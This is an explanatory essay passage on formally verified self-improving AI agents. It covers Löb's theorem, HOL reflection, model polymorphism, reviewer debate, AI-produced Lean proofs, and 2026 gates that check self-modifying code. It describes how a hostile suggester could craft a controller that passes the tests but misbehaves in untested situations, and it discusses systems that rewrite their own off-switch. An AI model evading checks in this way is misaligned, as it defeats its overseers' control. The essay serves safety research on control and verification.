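2. Run the suggester, which offers a command of its own and a theorem about it.
3. Check the theorem's form. Its conclusion must be that this command, after this observation, is no worse than this default.
4. Write out the suggested command if the theorem passes, and the default command if it doesn't.

Because the agent runs the default first, it has a command ready if the suggester offers nothing usable. Step 3 can be short because the agent relies on Candle, a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL). In such provers, a theorem is a special kind of data that only the prover's small kernel can create, one valid inference at a time. The suggester can use the kernel to make inferences but can't create a theorem any other way, so the agent only has to check what the theorem is about.

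Kumar and Fallenstein ran the suggester by splicing its code into the agent's own program. A more natural design would have the agent treat the suggester as text and execute it with a general "evaluate this" command. But the whole program has to be proved correct, and in 2017 researchers were still working out how to define such a command precisely and implement it in a way that could be verified.

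### A logic with a copy of itself inside

Proving the robot safe requires a step from "Candle's logic proves that this command is no worse than the default" to "this command is no worse than the default". Löb's theorem blocks this soundness step when the robot and the safety proof use the same theory. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) supplied software for taking the step under a known additional assumption.

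They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant, and distinguished two copies of its logic. People prove things about the agent in outer HOL. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic within outer HOL, where formulas and proofs are data. Kumar and others had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true under every interpretation of its symbols that satisfies its axioms. But nobody had shown that the inner symbols could mean the same as the outer ones. Without that link, an inner proof of "lever 7 is safe" would establish only a fact about a string of symbols.

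The 2015 software makes the link one formula at a time. Given a formula, it starts with the smallest parts and works upwards, and at each stage it produces a theorem that the inner and outer versions have the same meaning. HOL4's own kernel checks these theorems, so nobody has to trust the roughly 1,800 lines of code that find them. The result, for nearly any formula φ one cares to give it, is a theorem of the form

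if a large enough set exists and inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

The drawback is the condition about the set, which has to be as large as a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an infinite size that one can't reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists study such sizes routinely, but HOL can't prove that one exists.

One such assumption allows only one step of trust, because a proof in inner HOL can't use the assumption again. Fallenstein and Kumar explain when this is enough with the example of an operating system that may replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file. If every update has to leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, including its proof checker, the designers only have to establish once that the checker is correct and its logic is sound, and this covers every later version.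 If an update may change the mechanism, the old version has to rely on a proof about a new version that will itself rely on proofs about later versions.

For this harder case, they implemented *model polymorphism*, a relative of Fallenstein's construction with the unknown number κ. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it allows to replace it, behaves safely through t updates. Let Large(t) mean that there are t inaccessible sets, each smaller than the next. The system installs v only given a proof in inner HOL of

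for every t, Large(t) → Safe(t, v).

From the existence of that proof, the new theorem lets people in outer HOL conclude

for every t, Large(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

Trusting the proof has used up one large set. But installing v has also used up one update. If every version that the original system v₀ can install is safe through t updates, and v₀ behaves well until then, v₀ is safe through t + 1. The two changes cancel, leaving

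for every t, Large(t) → Safe(t, v₀).

This is the same statement that v₀ requires of its updates, so v₀ would pass its own test. Covering three updates, for example, takes three large sets. Trusting the first update's proof uses one, which leaves two for the other two updates.

Proving that the system is safe for any number of updates requires Large(t) for every t. This follows from ZFC plus the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a much larger set that set theorists often assume exists. That is a strong assumption for a claim about an operating system, though mathematicians have studied it for a long time.

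### Four more years of work

The 2015 software was a tool for reasoning about an agent, and Fallenstein and Kumar left the agent itself for later. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work that December, reported that building the tool had already revealed problems that weren't apparent from the theory. The most important came from a convenient HOL feature that lets one formula cover many types of object. The universe of sets that gives inner HOL its meaning is one of those types, and it can't contain a copy of itself. The obvious way to repeat the soundness step therefore required this universe to be smaller than itself, which is impossible.

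When Kumar and Fallenstein presented their progress in 2017, they had formalised Botworld, designed the agent, and proved part of the agent's correctness. Candle and the library for model polymorphism were still unfinished. The largest practical difficulty was how much inner HOL had to contain. Any proof the suggester offers is about Botworld, so inner HOL needs its own copy of Botworld's rules, a utility function for entire Botworld games, and the machinery for model polymorphism. With the 2015 software, doubling the number of definitions more than doubled the running time. They had begun a second version that adopts definitions as axioms wherever it can.

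They thought that a self-improving Botworld agent was possible but would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into prerequisites such as CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler.

Two years later, Kumar, by then at DeepMind, discussed the project in an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. Kumar said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and better understood what the proof and a prototype agent would require, but had finished neither the proof nor the agent.

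### What the reviewers thought

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, examined the 2015 paper as one of five recent results from MIRI. It found only one outside reviewer with the right background. That reviewer thought the work was technically impressive and beyond most computer scientists, whereas reviewers generally found the five results nontrivial but unimpressive.

The reviewer also identified two gaps, which Soares (2016) quotes and answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The paper was motivated by self-updating programs but didn't verify one, so the method might fail at a larger scale in ways that were hard to predict. It also defined what counts as a proof in inner HOL but apparently didn't provide a program inside HOL that could check one, which a self-updating system needs. Soares agreed with both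 points and added that the follow-up project was slow because HOL itself needed work. The trouble with definitions in 2017 suggests that the reviewer was right to worry about scale.

Open Philanthropy's technical advisers mostly doubted that the problem mattered. One thought agents that judge their reliability from evidence, as people do, would probably never run into it. Another expected agents to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. The second adviser also thought there were easier solutions. Designers could add soundness axioms repeatedly to get any finite number of generations, or let an agent improve its components separately as long as each kept some weak property.

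Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He said adding axioms would work in a sense, but MIRI was trying to understand how any system can reason sensibly about itself, and wasn't holding off on running a theorem-proving agent just because it was unwilling to pick a big number. If a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, he argued, it probably won't work well either. This is a reasonable defence of the theory but a weaker one of the engineering project, whose value depends more on whether anyone will want to verify such systems.

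Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. However, deep learning has made the suggester more practical. A language model can propose commands and write proofs about them, even though it doesn't reason by proving theorems.

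### Proofs by the million lines

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote in 2013 that large formal proofs still needed human guidance. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

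People still gave directions, but at a much higher level than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind. In September, dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which Anthropic notes was expected to take years. They proved 30,300 theorems, about 800 of which the final proof didn't need. When Axiom Math later formalised the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, its staff imposed only a loose hierarchy. A member of the technical staff told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that the agents found tasks for themselves.

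The people who rely on these proofs are in much the same position as the verifier. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared full confidence in the proof the next day. Checking also catches mistakes that the suggester inherits from published work. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that while formalising the classification, they found a problem in a published argument for a theorem they needed and had to prove the theorem another way.

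Finding proofs is no longer the bottleneck it was in 2017. Much of the four person-years that Kumar and Fallenstein expected to need would have gone into writing formal proofs and definitions, and AI agents now produce both in bulk. The Stacks Project is the closer comparison because its difficulty lay in keeping thousands of interdependent definitions consistent, which the inner copy of Botworld also requires. Speed could still be a problem once the agent is running. Twenty-four days is fast for 15,000 pages of mathematics, but a suggester operating a floodgate might have only an hour to find a proof while the water rises.

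People still have to check that specifications are right. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous mathematical foundation for a theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Lean could confirm that the proof was valid, but a committee of five physicists needed until 10 November to confirm that the roughly one million lines of Lean corresponded to the actual problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists didn't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, and they didn't need to for this check.

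The physicists could compare the code with an official statement of the problem, but no such statement exists for "nothing that matters has been disturbed". Kumar and Fallenstein put "Specifications Needed!" first in their list of what formal methods for AI needed next. They also suggested looking for designs in which a hard property, such as security, follows from the overall architecture once each part computes what it should. Their example was seL4, an operating-system kernel whose security had been established this way.

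Better proof search doesn't help with the soundness step either. If T is consistent, it can't prove its own soundness schema, so no suggester, however capable, could find a proof in T. An AI system might discover a way around the obstacle that needs weaker assumptions than a tower of inaccessible cardinals, but somebody would still have to decide whether to accept them.

### Gates for self-modifying software

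Several designs from 2026 put a checker between an AI system and changes to its own code. None is a complete suggester-verifier agent, and they avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem mainly by limiting what can change.

Amin's gate allows a change to a running interpreter only with a Lean proof that the change preserves existing behaviour. Otherwise, the interpreter stays as it was. Preserving behaviour is transitive, like "at least as good as" in the 2014 design, so the original behaviour remains intact after any number of allowed changes.

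The rule for admitting changes can also change. Amin arranges the interpreters in levels, each of which runs the one below, and stores the rule for each gate in the level above it. A program may rewrite that rule only if the rewrite passes the next gate up. Lean's kernel is outside these levels and checks the proofs at every level. The system never has to rely on a checker that one of its successors has built, so the soundness step isn't needed. Amin leaves the theory of repeated self-reference open.

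*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs to programs that call language models. A planning model writes the program and gives each call a contract, a formula in first-order logic that the output must satisfy. A wrapper samples outputs from the called model and rejects those that break the contract. If no sample passes, it returns a fallback that provably satisfies the contract. The verifier must then prove that the whole program obeys a set of hard constraints.

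That proof holds for every possible setting of the called models' parameters. Later training adjusts only those parameters, so it leaves the verifier unchanged and no one has to repeat the proof. Similarly, a parent at the floodgate doesn't need to know how its child's suggester works. The planner doesn't have to be trusted to write strong enough contracts, because the proof about the whole program fails if one is too weak. Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on program verification, symbolic mathematics and the use of software tools under a company's policies. They found no violations of the constraints, and better performance than from systems without them.

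A gate can also accept statistical evidence instead of proofs. One such design freezes a base model and allows changes only to a small adapter that steers the model and to the software around it, excluding the gate itself. The gate accepts a change only if test results support it strongly enough, and then issues a certificate that people can audit. Otherwise the previous version stays in place.

The certificates draw on a fixed error budget, which partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry that small risks add up over many rewrites. Suppose the budget is a 5% chance of ever admitting a bad change. The gate could allow a 2.5% risk for the first change, 1.25% for the second and so on, and the total would stay below 5% however many changes it admitted. The tenth change would be allowed a risk of only about 1 in 20,000, so it would need much stronger evidence than the first.

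But the certificate covers only situations like those in the tests. If a new controller for the floodgate passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, it could still fail about 0.3% of the time. A hostile suggester would look for a controller that behaves perfectly in every situation the tests are likely to include but opens the gate in some other situation, which a proof would also have to cover.

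### Replacing the checker

Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, lets a user replace its entire proof checker if the user proves that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could already prove. As with the split criterion for internal changes, this requires showing that certain proofs exist, not that their conclusions are true. The new checker can be faster than the old one. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to require only that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would also allow checkers that can prove more, but they left this for future work.

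A developer who posts as emberian has since built *svenvs* on the same tools. In it, an untrusted program acts through a gate, and Candle checks the proofs behind every change to the system. In one demonstration, the untrusted program is a small language model without its usual safeguards, and the gate approves or blocks each of its actions. Emberian has proved that replacing Candle's kernel is safe if the new kernel is a sound extension of the old one, but hasn't carried out such a replacement. The running system can add rules to its toolkit once it has proved them safe, but it can't change the kernel.

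*svenvs* still has one unproven assumption, that a kernel may certify a successor with a stronger logic. Emberian's route to a proof uses the library that Fallenstein and Kumar wrote in 2015. Emberian attributes the difficulty to processing time and memory, not to a gap in the logic. The library's running time was already a problem in 2017.

Emberian also tries to make the specification smaller. The designers define a state called "home" instead of everything that counts as safe, and the gate blocks any action that would leave the operator unable to return the system to that state. The system may rewrite its own off-switch if it proves that the new one is no weaker and still works within a deadline. People still have to define "home" well. If "home" at the floodgate only meant that the floodgate was half open, the system could pull a lever that flooded the valley, as long as the operator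 could return the floodgate to half open afterwards.
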